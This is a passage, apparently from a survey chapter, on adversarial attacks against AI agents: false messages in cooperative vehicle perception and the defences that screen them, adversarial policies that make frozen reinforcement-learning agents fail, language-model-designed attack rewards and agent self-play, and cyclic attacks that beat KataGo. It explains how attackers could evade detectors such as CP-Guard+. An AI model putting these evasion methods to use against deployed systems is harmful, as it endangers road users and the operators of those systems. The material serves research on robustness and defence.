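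A generator trained on HEAL lowered STAMP's score to 7.2, nearly as far as one trained on STAMP, because both systems convert features into similar continuous formats. No generator transferred to CodeFilling, whose score stayed at 85 or 86. CodeFilling rounds each feature to the nearest entry in its list, which usually wipes out a change made for another system. Wang and colleagues confirmed this by adding the change from HEAL's generator after the rounding, which lowered the score from 85.6 to 38.7.

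Rounding also blocks the gradient, so some of CodeFilling's resistance is gradient masking. An attack allowed to swap list entries freely lowered the score to 68.6, which Wang and colleagues treat as roughly the most damage possible. But HetPoison lowered it to 64.6 when they raised its allowance by half, so the lowest possible score must be below 68.6.

### Searching for honest partners

The best-known defence, ROBOSAC, looks for a group of partners that contains no attacker. Li and colleagues based it on the idea that honest partners should add to what the victim sees without contradicting it. The victim first detects objects from its own data alone. It then draws $s$ partners at random, detects objects using their messages as well, and compares the two sets of boxes. If they agree well enough, it keeps the joint result. Otherwise it draws again, and if it runs out of tries, it relies on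 its own data.

If a share $\eta$ of the partners are attackers, Li and colleagues put the chance that a draw contains none of them at $(1-\eta)^s$. To find a clean group with probability $p$, the victim then needs at most

$$N = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln\big(1 - (1-\eta)^s\big)} \right\rceil$$

tries. With one attacker in five and groups of three, the chance per draw is $0.8^3 = 0.512$, and seven tries are enough for 99% certainty.

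The formula is too optimistic for small teams because it treats each partner in a group as an independent draw. If one of five partners is the attacker, only four of the ten possible groups of three leave it out, so the true chance of drawing a group without the attacker is 0.4. For groups of four, the formula gives 0.41, but the true chance is 0.2. Nine tries at drawing a group of four without the attacker should succeed 99% of the time by the formula and 87% by exact counting, while Li and colleagues measured 89%.

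ROBOSAC worked well in tests on 100 scans of one simulated intersection with six vehicles. Average precision was 39.7 with no defence, 63.5 when the victim used only its own data, and 77.3 with ROBOSAC and up to seven tries. With three partners known to be honest, it would have been 78.0. ROBOSAC did almost as well against Carlini and Wagner's attack as against projected gradient descent, since it makes no assumption about how the attacker computes the false message.

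The main drawback is the time the search takes. Each try took 27 milliseconds on a powerful graphics card, so about seven tries fit between scans at five scans a second, but only about three at ten a second. The victim can search once and remember whom to trust if the team stays the same, but on a road, partners change constantly.

The number of tries also depends on the share of attackers, which ROBOSAC assumes is fixed. If the victim doesn't know this share, it can start by trusting everyone and shrink the group until the results agree. In the tests, this gave a close estimate of the share within about three scans.

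A more serious assumption of ROBOSAC is that an attack changes the detections a lot. Li and colleagues acknowledged that a subtle attack could get past it and said they knew of none, but PosePert is such an attack.

### Judging each message separately

Later defences avoid repeated draws by giving every partner a score. MADE (Yangheng Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tests partners one at a time with two statistics. One measures how well the detections match the victim's own, and the other uses feature reconstruction error to spot abnormal messages. LUCIA (Wang, Muller and colleagues, 2025) measures how far each vehicle's whole feature map is from the others and gives distant maps less weight.

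CP-Guard+, a defence by Hu and colleagues, checks a partner's message without first running object detection. It subtracts the partner's feature map from the victim's, and a classifier labels the difference as honest or malicious. Subtraction removes the parts of the scene on which both agents agree, and it worked better than giving the classifier the two maps side by side. Hu and colleagues trained the classifier on 42,200 labelled examples with five kinds of attack. A second training loss groups the differences from honest partners around one centre and those from malicious partners around another, in the hope that unfamiliar attacks will also fall far from the honest centre.

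When the attacker could change each number in a message by up to 0.25, CP-Guard+ caught 97.4% of false messages and wrongly flagged 0.09% of honest ones. With a limit of 0.1, which Tu and colleagues had used, it caught 82.1%. Nearly all the misses were one-step attacks or random noise, which are also the least harmful. When Hu and colleagues left the one-step attack out of training, the classifier caught only 28.6% of that attack's messages at the 0.1 limit.

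CP-Guard+ processed about 70 scans per second in its paper's tests, compared with 57 for MADE and 21 for ROBOSAC. With one attacker and a limit of 0.25, average precision over three attacks was 71.9 with CP-Guard+, 65.3 with MADE, 62.2 with ROBOSAC and 25.2 with no defence.

CP-Guard+ has a doubtful lead of about 25 points under a stricter rule, which requires boxes to overlap by 70% instead of 50%. The scores of MADE and ROBOSAC drop by around 20 points under this rule, while those of CP-Guard+ and the undefended detector hardly change. In Li and colleagues' own tests, ROBOSAC lost only about three points. The older defences may have run with a different detector or poorer settings.

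Hu and colleagues state that they did not test an attacker who tries to evade their classifier. Such an attacker could add the classifier's output to its loss and search for a message that both fools the detector and looks honest to the classifier. Sun and colleagues broke GvG-PointNet++ this way, and nothing in the design of CP-Guard+ prevents the same attack.

### PosePert as a test of the defences

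Zhang and colleagues tested several of these defences against PosePert, setting each to flag 5% of honest cases. Flagging cases at random would therefore catch 5% of attacks. When the shifts were at most half a metre, CAD caught 5% to 13%, and LUCIA and MADE caught 5% to 8%. ROBOSAC caught no more than 5%, even when the shifts were larger.

LUCIA fails because it compares whole maps. A map has about 140,000 cells, and the attack changes well under 1% of them, so the attacker's average trust score fell only from 0.509 to 0.494. Zhang and colleagues' own defence, PoseGuard, checks one object at a time. From the objects that could affect the car's path, it selects those whose position differs between the joint detection and the victim's own detection, then compares all the vehicles' features in the small area around each one. This takes less than 5 milliseconds. It caught 58% to 84% of the attacks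 in simulation and about half of those in real recordings.

PoseGuard mostly detects the amplification, because features two or three times their normal size stand out. An attacker can omit that step. In tests of PosePert's components, Zhang and colleagues tried a simpler version without the amplification or the correcting network. In simulation it still succeeded in 42% to 68% of cases, and PoseGuard caught only 9% to 15%. They describe this as a trade-off for the attacker, but for some detectors the loss in success is small compared with the drop in detection. With V2VNet, the simpler version lowered the success rate from 94% to 68% and PoseGuard's detection rate from 99% to 15%.

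### Several attackers at once

A defence that compares partners with each other can fail if several of them send similar false messages. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GLST*, tested this on Where2comm, which saves bandwidth by sending only the cells its network rates as informative. They used an existing attack, Pretend Benign, which divides the map into regions. It leaves detections mostly intact where vehicles see objects clearly, hides objects that the victim detects only weakly, and invents objects where the victim has little evidence either way. Where2comm is also likely to send these same cells and give them weight.

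One such attacker lowered average precision from 91 to 37 but added fewer than two false detections per scan. Projected gradient descent lowered it to 4 but added about 29 false detections per scan, which any monitoring software would flag.

GLST, the defence that He and colleagues propose, computes three trust scores for each vehicle and adds them up:

$$t_i = 0.3\, t_i^{\mathrm{global}} + 0.5\, t_i^{\mathrm{local}} + 0.2\, t_i^{\mathrm{struct}}$$

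The global score compares whole feature maps, as LUCIA does. The local score covers only cells where the victim's features are strong but its detections are uncertain, and measures how far each partner departs from a weighted average there. The structural score measures how closely the pattern of a partner's features resembles the victim's. The sum of these scores determines the weight of the partner's message. The table shows average precision under Pretend Benign.

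| Defence | 1 attacker | 2 attackers | 3 attackers | 4 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 22 | 17 | 9 |
| ROBOSAC | 49 | 75 | 66 | 50 |
| LUCIA | 85 | 25 | 13 | 11 |
| GLST | 82 | 79 | 67 | 67 |

LUCIA's collapse against two attackers is the clearest result. A single false map differs from the honest ones, but two false maps resemble each other, which raises the trust in both. With two attackers, LUCIA's average score was 0.62 for attackers and 0.68 for honest vehicles. Oddly, ROBOSAC did much better against two attackers than against one, and He and colleagues do not explain why. Against four attackers using projected gradient descent, ROBOSAC matched GLST.

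The attackers in these tests worked independently, and none of them took GLST into account. An attacker who knows the three scores could try to compute a message that keeps all of them high. That may be harder than keeping one score high, but nobody has measured how much harder. He and colleagues call GLST lightweight but don't report its running time.

### Objects that only other vehicles see

ROBOSAC, MADE, CP-Guard+, PoseGuard and GLST all use the victim's own view as a reference. If a roadside laser is jamming the victim's LiDAR, that reference is wrong, and honest partners may look like attackers.

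The victim also has no data of its own to check messages about areas it cannot see, such as the far side of a truck, and those are the areas where it needs help. In Wang and colleagues' tests of HetPoison, the ROBOSAC defence cut the share of objects that disappeared from 76% to 26% on HEAL and from 91% to 15% on STAMP. But among objects that only the other vehicles could see, between 86% and 98% still disappeared, about as many as with no defence. If the victim excludes its partners or falls back on its own view, it still cannot detect a pedestrian hidden from it.

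LUCIA compares the partners' features directly and did somewhat better on these objects, though 66% to 75% of them still disappeared. But it also raised false detections from 4.2 to about 5.5 per scan. LUCIA can help only if an honest vehicle also sees the object. If only the attacker can see a pedestrian, it can leave the pedestrian out of its message and doesn't need an adversarial example.

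## Opponents trained to make an agent fail

A false message is dangerous because a vehicle acts on it, and a trained agent likewise acts on what it observes. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) applied the fast gradient sign method to policies that play Atari games from screen pixels.

The method needs a loss, which normally depends on a correct label, and a game doesn't come with a correct action for every frame. Huang and colleagues assumed that a well-trained policy's preferred action is the right one. For a screen $x$ and a policy $\pi$, the attack is

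$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x [-\log \pi(a^* \mid x)]\big), \qquad a^* = \arg\max_a \pi(a \mid x)$$

so every pixel moves in the direction that makes the policy less sure of its own choice. Some policies only score the actions and always take the highest-scoring one, which leaves no useful gradient. For those, the attack first converts the scores into probabilities.

Policies for all four games tested were vulnerable, whichever of three algorithms had trained them. In many cases, changing each pixel by 0.001 on a scale of 0 to 1 cut the score by half or more. That is about a quarter of the smallest step an ordinary image file can store, so saving the altered screen as a file would erase the attack. Changing a few pixels by a large amount did even more damage. In Pong, this version of the attack drew a fake ball below the real one. Attacks transferred between policies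 for the same game, though they became weaker the less the attacker knew about the target. Researchers have since adapted projected gradient descent to attack policies, according to *RoAd-RL* (2026), a library of such attacks.

Attacking each frame separately is wasteful, because one wrong move may cost nothing while another loses the game. Later attackers use reinforcement learning to choose their changes. *CIVA* (2026) writes the objective of one such attack, PA-AD, as

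$$\max_{\phi} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta_t\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

where $\phi$ stands for the weights of the attacker's network, $r_t$ is the victim's reward at step $t$, and $\delta_t$ is the change to its observation. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) showed that an optimal attacker of this kind exists for any fixed agent. The learned attackers in that paper were much stronger than earlier ones, and it proposed training agent and attacker in alternation as a defence.

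All of these attacks edit the victim's input, which real attackers can rarely do. In *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) estimate that breaking into a game server to do this would take tens of thousands of hours of expert work.

### Training against a frozen victim

Gleave and colleagues trained an adversarial policy, an opponent that makes a particular victim fail by acting in the environment they share. The attacker can play against the victim any number of times but cannot see its weights or edit its observations. The victim no longer learns, which the researchers consider realistic because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then stop training it.

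Freezing the victim turns the two-player game into an ordinary learning problem for one agent. If the victim's policy $\pi_\nu$ is fixed, its reactions are just part of how the world responds to the adversary. The chance of reaching state $s'$ after the adversary takes action $a_\alpha$ in state $s$ is

$$T_\alpha(s' \mid s, a_\alpha) = \sum_{a_\nu} \pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_\nu)$$

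Here $T$ gives the rules of the original game and $a_\nu$ is the victim's action. Suppose a runner swerves 80% of the time when its opponent lies down, and half of those swerves end in a fall. If the runner never falls otherwise, lying down is a move that makes it fall 40% of the time, and the adversary can discover this without knowing why.

The adversary then looks for the policy $\pi_\alpha$ that earns the most reward over the game:

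$$\max_{\pi_\alpha} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_\alpha\big(s_t, a_{\alpha,t}, s_{t+1}\big)\Big]$$

The discount $\gamma$, set to 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. The adversary received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw. Any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can solve this problem, and Gleave and colleagues used PPO, a common one.

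### A blocker that never stands up

The victims were simulated robots trained by self-play as wrestlers, penalty takers and runners. Each robot senses its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints. Training the adversaries took about eight hours on four processor cores and used 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the victims.

In the running game, a normal blocker stopped the runner in 47% of games. The best adversary from five training runs stopped the runner in 86%, although it never stood up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. The adversarial goalkeeper also stayed on the ground.

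Wrestlers lose as soon as they fall, so the wrestling adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of the time, less often than the best normal opponents.

The adversary's success depended on what the runner saw, rather than on skill at blocking. Gleave and colleagues tested this by blinding the runner to its opponent, fixing the opponent's observed position at a typical starting pose. The blinded runner won 99% of its games against the adversary. Against a normal blocker, as expected, the blinded runner did worse, and the blocker's win rate rose from 47% to 78%.

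This result also means that the ranking of the two runners depends on the opponent, since the sighted one is better against normal blockers and the blinded one is better against the adversary. Self-play tends to rely on the assumption that a policy which beats stronger opponents is better overall, and Gleave and colleagues warn against this.

Unfamiliarity alone was not enough to make the victims lose in the running and wrestling games, where opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time. The evidence from the penalty game is weaker, because goalkeepers that behaved this way won 30% to 50% of the time.

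Gleave and colleagues also recorded the activations inside the victims' networks and fitted a statistical model to those recorded against a normal opponent. Under this model, the victims' activations were least likely against the adversary. They were only slightly more likely against the random opponent, yet that opponent hardly ever won outside the penalty game. Unusual activations may be necessary for the attack, but they don't explain which unusual behaviour makes a victim fall.

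Adversaries may also do better when they control more of the victim's inputs. They did much worse when the wrestlers had four-legged "ant" bodies, where the victim observes 15 numbers about its opponent's position, than when they had humanoid bodies, where it observes 24. Gleave and colleagues take this as support for the idea that more inputs make a policy easier to attack, as researchers had argued for image classifiers. But four legs are presumably also harder to topple than two, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the extra inputs.

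### Retraining the victim

The obvious defence is to keep training the victim against the adversary that beats it. In the running game, this cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play well against a normal blocker. Training against both kinds of opponent worked better, though the normal blocker still won 57% of the time, up from just under half before the retraining.

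Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack on the retrained runners. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one, and they also beat the original runner. But they won by lying on the ground so that the runner tripped over them. Retraining had apparently removed the weakness that let an opponent win without contact. Gleave and colleagues suggested continuing the process with a growing pool of varied opponents, and *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022) pursued this idea. A team that included Gleave later used the same attack against programs that play Go.

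### Attackers who know more

Gleave and colleagues' adversary gets one signal per game, whether it won. An attacker who can also see the victim's observations and actions can learn faster. Wu and colleagues trained two extra networks on this information, one that predicts what the victim will observe next and one that imitates its policy. With these, the adversary can estimate how the victim would have reacted to a different move. Its training adds a term to the usual objective:

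$$\lambda_t \big( \|\hat a_{t+1} - a_{t+1}\|_1 - \|\hat o_{t+1} - o_{t+1}\|_1 \big)$$

Here $o$ and $a$ are the victim's actual observation and action, and $\hat o$ and $\hat a$ are the predicted ones after the different move. The term rewards moves that change the victim's action a lot while hardly changing its observation, which is also the aim of an adversarial image. The weight $\lambda_t$ is larger when the victim's decision depends heavily on the adversary's position. The attacker estimates this dependence from the gradient of the imitation network.

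This raised the average win rate from 50% to 60% in the robot games and from 90% to 100% in a simulated version of Pong. Wu and colleagues argue that the attacker would have the information it needs because both players see the same world. That argument is doubtful for the robots, which also observe the forces on their own joints. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) likewise trains an imitator alongside the adversary, but simply gives the adversary the predicted next action as an extra input.

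Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, gave the adversary direct access to the victim's network. At every step of a simulated football match, the adversary could see some combination of the probabilities of the victim's possible actions, the victim's own estimate of how well it was doing, and the activations in the network's last layer. The estimate is useful because what is good for the victim is bad for the adversary, so reversing the estimate's sign gives a measure of the adversary's own prospects.

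On average over 20 victims, adversaries that saw the victim's activations did as well after 5 million steps as an ordinary adversary did after 50 million. Seeing only the action probabilities and the estimate also helped, but less. Casper and colleagues point out that developers have this access to their own agents and outsiders usually don't, so the method is more useful for finding weaknesses before release than for attacking.

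### Games that are not zero-sum

An adversary that maximises its own reward also minimises the victim's, but only if the game is zero-sum. Many games are not, because both players may get the same reward for a draw or earn points during play, for example by collecting resources. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* adds that victims trained in games with shared gains should be easier to exploit, because they may have learned to cooperate.

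Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, therefore trained the adversary to maximise a difference:

$$\max_{\pi_\alpha} \; \big( V^\alpha(s) - V^\nu(s) \big)$$

$V^\alpha$ and $V^\nu$ are the adversary's and the victim's expected total rewards from state $s$ onwards. The attacker needs to know the victim's rewards as they arrive, but not its observations or weights. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the new objective is equivalent to the old one in a strictly zero-sum game.

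The difference was largest in StarCraft II, a strategy game with many intermediate rewards, where Guo and colleagues' adversary won 98% of games and Gleave and colleagues' won 31%. Guo and colleagues also repeated the blinding test. The table shows the share of games that the victim won or drew.

| Game | New attack, victim sees | New attack, victim blinded | Older attack, victim sees | Older attack, victim blinded |
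|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty kicks | 14% | 94% | 45% | 97% |
| Running past a blocker | 26% | 98% | 48% | 97% |
| Wrestling, humanoids | 53% | 67% | 65% | 68% |
| Wrestling, ants | 86% | 87% | 91% | 95% |
| StarCraft II | 2% | 24% | 64% | 98% |

The first two rows confirm that those adversaries win by influencing what the victim sees. In StarCraft II, however, a victim that could not see the new adversary still lost 76% of its games, so that adversary must have won partly by other means, possibly just by playing well.

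In ant wrestling, the new adversary took advantage of a rule that counted a game as a draw if a player fell without having touched its opponent. It jumped to the ground on purpose, and most games ended in draws. Gleave and colleagues had changed this rule in their version. Blinding the victim made no difference, because the adversary was exploiting the rule rather than the victim.

Guo and colleagues retrained the victims on a mixture of normal and adversarial games. This hardly affected their results against normal opponents, except in StarCraft II, where their win rate rose from 46% to 83%. A StarCraft II victim retrained against the older attack won or drew 87% of games against that attack but only 4% against the new one. A victim retrained against the new attack won or drew 89% of games against the new attack and 99% against the older one. The adversaries in these tests were trained before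 the victims were retrained, so the results don't show whether an adversary trained against the retrained victims would succeed.

### Bystanders who interfere

An attacker may be unable to enter the victim's game as an opponent or take over one of its teammates. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) instead attacks the victim through neutral agents, which share its surroundings but take no part in its task. In StarCraft II these were extra units on neither side, and in a driving simulator they were other cars on the road.

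The attacker in this setting doesn't know the victims' rewards, so Peng and colleagues built its reward from two ways the victims' task can fail, damage to the victims and delay to the task. They added the two together with weights chosen by hand for each task.

A neutral agent also sees only its own surroundings, and learns whether the victims failed only when the episode ends. To get feedback at every step, Peng and colleagues trained a network $M$ with a memory of earlier observations to divide the final result among the steps, by minimising

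$$\Big( R_{\mathrm{final}} - \sum_{t=1}^{l} M(o_t) \Big)^2$$

where $o_t$ is what the neutral agents observe at step $t$, $l$ is the number of steps, and $R_{\mathrm{final}}$ is the reward for the whole episode. With two adversaries on one StarCraft II map, training took 2 million episodes with this network and 18 million with a conventional reward.

The attack lowered the victims' win rates on four StarCraft II maps from at least 95% to at most 10%. On a simulated highway with three adversarial cars and three victims, the success rate fell from 100% to 12%. At an intersection with three adversaries and one victim, it fell from 72% to 28%. The label "neutral" is questionable for cars that can block or hit the victim. The baseline is also no attack. Testing with neutral agents that moved at random or stood still would show how much of the damage came from learned behaviour and how much from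 unfamiliar objects in the way.

Retraining the victims on one StarCraft II map raised their win rate from 0% to 80% under attack, but lowered it from 95% to 35% without an attack. Peng and colleagues also tested *PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a defence with a mathematical guarantee that covers only zero-sum games between two players. On the simplest map, it kept the victim's win rate at 82%, but the rate fell to 38% after the attacker changed the number of adversaries and retrained them. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, but it shows that the guarantee helps little when a third party can join in.

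### Attacks that language models help to design

Choosing a reward by hand takes skill, and a reward that suits one victim may not suit another. Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, had a language model, GPT-4o, write the adversary's reward function as program code. Their method, ARCS, repeats four steps:

1. The model receives a description of the game and its variables, and writes four candidate reward functions.
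2. Each candidate trains an adversary for a short time.
3. The model receives the training records and picks the best candidate.
4. That candidate and its record go into the prompt for the next round.

Four rounds and 32 calls to the model were enough to produce the final reward. For humanoid wrestling, this reward combined a score for standing steadily with one for unbalancing the opponent, and it shifted emphasis from the first to the second as the adversary began to win.

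ARCS then looks for critical states, where a mistake harms the victim most. A separate small policy learns to pick a limited number of states where replacing the victim's action with a random one lowers the victim's reward as much as possible. The adversary then trains further with a bonus at those states for changing the victim's action while barely changing its observation, much as in Wu and colleagues' method. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

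| Task | Gleave and colleagues | Guo and colleagues (2021) | Rewards by GPT-4o | The same, with critical states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrestling, humanoids | 37% | 51% | 60% | 65% |
| Running past a blocker | 51% | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Penalty kicks | 68% | 80% | 87% | 91% |
| Merging onto a highway | 33% | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Leaving a highway | 28% | 41% | 51% | 55% |
| Handling a car that cuts in | 27% | 33% | 51% | 54% |

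The rewards GPT-4o wrote added 6 to 9 percentage points over the best earlier method in the robot games, and 10 to 18 in the driving tasks. Some of this gain may come from trying sixteen rewards instead of one. Gleave and colleagues' method scores 51% in the running game here, far below the 86% they had reported. Guo and colleagues also got about half when they reran it. The most likely reason for the gap is that 86% was the best of five runs. GPT-4o is several generations old, so a current model might well design better rewards.

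In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security*, Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used coding agents built on Anthropic's Claude models to write the attacks. In each of eight generations, attacking agents wrote programs to disrupt a simulated robot, and a defending agent wrote one program to protect it from all of them. Both sides then received the results and the opponent's code. The attack programs could send false messages inside the robot's software, a kind of access that Gleave and colleagues had ruled out.

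In the driving test, a simulated car had to cover 60 metres of empty road. By the third generation, the defending agent had written a backup driver that took over when the normal software received false data, and the car reached its goal in all five matches. The backup driver switched itself off if it detected another program sending commands to the car's controls. In the next generation, an attacking agent's program deliberately sent such commands, the backup driver shut down, and the car crashed. Over all eight generations, the car reached its goal in 18 of 40 matches.

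The second test was a three-metre walk by a humanoid robot. Some attacks did no harm even without a defence. Against the rest, the defended robot finished 11 of 90 walks. One attack faked a gradually increasing tilt, so its early values passed the defence's filter. The defending agent lowered the filter's limit from about 20 degrees to 13, and the robot then finished two of three walks. A later attack kept a false rotation reading just below another of the filter's limits.

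## Attacks and defences in Go

The simulated robots that Gleave and colleagues attacked were less capable than people, so they might have failed for lack of skill. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) by attacking KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Connected stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling all of them. A player may pass instead of placing a stone. Two passes in a row end the game, and the player who controls more of the board wins.

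Go is a hard test for an attacker. The attacker can only place a stone or pass, so it cannot physically interfere with a Go program or add noise to its input. KataGo also plays far better than any human. Self-play is a kind of adversarial training, since the program always trains against an opponent that is trying to beat it. In theory, an idealised form of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Go is too complex for perfect play, so KataGo had to have some weaknesses, but self-play should already have removed those that are easy to find.

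### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo's neural network looks at a board position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. Playing directly from these probabilities, it is about as strong as a weak professional. It plays much better with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and adds one position at a time to a growing tree. From a position $x$, the search moves to the next position $c$ with the highest value of

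$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\, P(c)\, \frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}$$

$\bar V(c)$ is the average estimate of winning over all positions explored beyond $c$, $P(c)$ is the probability the network gives to that move, and $S$ counts the positions explored so far from $x$ or $c$. The constant $\alpha$ sets how much the search explores.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $S(x)$ is 101. One move has an average estimate of 0.60, a probability of 0.5 and 60 explored positions, so it scores 0.60 + 0.5 × 10/61 = 0.68. Another has an average estimate of 0.55, a probability of 0.2 and 5 explored positions, so it scores 0.55 + 0.2 × 10/6 = 0.88. The search tries the second move next, despite its slightly lower estimate, because few of the explored positions follow that move. When the search ends, KataGo favours the move it explored most.

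Visits, the number of positions a program explores per move, measure how much it searches. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo becomes stronger than the best humans at about 128 visits. They link results between different programs to get this estimate, so it assumes that a program that beats stronger programs would also beat people by a corresponding margin.

### Training against KataGo

The attack is grey-box and the victim is frozen, as in the robot experiments. Wang and colleagues adapted KataGo's training method, self-play, in which a program learns from both sides of each game. In their version, victim-play, the adversary plays against KataGo and learns only from its own moves, because the aim is to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

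The adversary also searches before each move, but an ordinary search would assume that the opponent chooses moves the same way the adversary does. The modified search uses the formula above only on the adversary's turns. On KataGo's turns, it samples a reply from the probabilities given by KataGo's network. This models KataGo exactly when KataGo plays without search, but underestimates its strength when it searches. Running KataGo's full search for every simulated reply would correct this, but would multiply the computation by KataGo's number of visits.

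A new network with random weights would lose every game against KataGo and learn little about winning. The adversary therefore started training against early versions of KataGo, which the project publishes, and moved to a later version whenever its win rate passed a threshold. Once the adversary could beat the final version without search, Wang and colleagues gradually increased the number of visits in KataGo's search, up to 131,072. The adversary's network had 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in the final KataGo.

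"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" reports the adversary's training compute as well as its win rate, since anyone with enough compute could beat KataGo by training a stronger program. The adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats amateurs, but amateurs beat the adversary. This circle of results indicates that the adversary wins by exploiting a weakness in KataGo rather than by being better at Go in general.

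### Winning by a pass

The first adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Training it took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one Nvidia V100 graphics card, 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo.

This adversary secures one corner and scatters stones across much of the rest of the board. By human standards those stones are dead, meaning KataGo could capture them at will, and KataGo is far ahead. KataGo passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. But the computer rules KataGo was using don't remove dead stones. An empty area counts for a player only if no enemy stones border it, so the adversary's corner counts and most of KataGo's territory doesn't.

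KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games. After its last move, it predicted, on average, that it would win by 134.5 points, although it was one move from losing by 86. The adversary's network predicted the results almost perfectly, so a neural network can learn to judge these positions.

Human players would agree to remove the dead stones, so the attack depends on a scoring convention, though one that KataGo had trained with. Letting KataGo search with only 32 visits was enough to stop it. Wang and colleagues also wrote a patch that prevents KataGo from passing until its only remaining moves are inside its own secure territory, and the adversary then lost every game. The patch created a smaller weakness, because in some standoffs whoever plays first loses stones, and the patched KataGo cannot pass to avoid playing first.

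### Capturing a loop of stones

Wang and colleagues then ran the same attack against the patched KataGo. The new adversary won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search and 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, at which its play is estimated to be far above human level. The adversary won slightly more often, 97.3% of the time, against the unpatched version, so it was not exploiting the patch.

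This adversary makes KataGo build a group that loops round and connects to itself. In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90% before move 10. On move 20, the adversary began a small group that looked dead, and KataGo surrounded it. From move 74, the adversary surrounded KataGo's encircling stones over more than a hundred moves. KataGo could have saved them until move 189, with moves that even a player with a few months' experience might find, but it played elsewhere and lost the whole loop.

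KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of such a game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The loops are normally very rare. KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggested that programs like it have trouble judging whether a group that forms a loop can survive.

More search helps KataGo, but the adversary still won 82% of games at a million visits per move and 72% at ten million. Each figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate at ten million visits could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. KataGo also ran 1,024 search threads in parallel in that test, which tends to make each visit less useful. But ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, so extra search is not a practical defence.

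To test the effect of more search, a Go expert on the team identified KataGo's last chance to win in each of ten games it had lost at 1,600 visits to an earlier version of the adversary. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of the ten positions. The fully trained adversary sets traps that KataGo must look further ahead to avoid. In games this adversary won against KataGo at ten million visits, the capture came on average 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to avoid it, compared with 6.4 in the earlier games. In five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

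Training this adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of KataGo's training compute, although the adversary played less than 2% as many games. Most of that compute went to making KataGo search deeply during the later games. In a later paper, several of the same researchers gave a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute, which lowers the share to 10%.

### Other programs and human players

The cyclic adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other programs set to play above human level. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat such programs, and the adversary's search still predicted KataGo's replies rather than its actual opponent's.

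Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. The attacker builds an inner group that induces the program to surround it, then surrounds the resulting loop and makes its capture certain before the program detects the threat. The attacker must also hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on KGS, an online Go server, and beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. He also won after giving the KGS bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically any opponent. Others have since used cyclic attacks to beat several more programs, including FineArt and Sai.

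The adversary plays badly. A novice on the team beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The public played more than 2,300 games against it on KGS, where its rating settled at novice level. This comparison is imperfect because the adversary's search modelled its human opponents as KataGo. Wang and colleagues doubt that an accurate model of people would have helped much, because the adversary also did poorly against some other versions of KataGo.

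A very early KataGo network resisted one of the adversary's intermediate strategies better than the final network did, apparently by luck. When far ahead, the early network made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them saved the group under attack.

### Three defences

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether three defences could remove the weakness: KataGo's own training on cyclic positions, a longer contest between attacker and defender, and a different type of neural network. They wanted a program that makes no losing mistakes a person could easily correct, and that an adversary trained with little compute cannot reliably beat.

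The table shows how often trained adversaries beat each defended program. Cost is the adversary's total training compute as a share of the program's training compute. All adversaries used 600 visits. A dash means the result is not part of the paper's main comparison.

| Defence | Attack | Cost | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 | Wins at 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | Original cyclic | 10% | – | 97% | – |
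| Hand-built positions (May 2023) | Retrained cyclic | 13% | – | 47% | – |
| Hand-built positions (December 2023) | Gift | 6% | 91% | – | – |
| Hand-built positions (December 2023) | Retrained cyclic | 13% | – | 65% | 27% |
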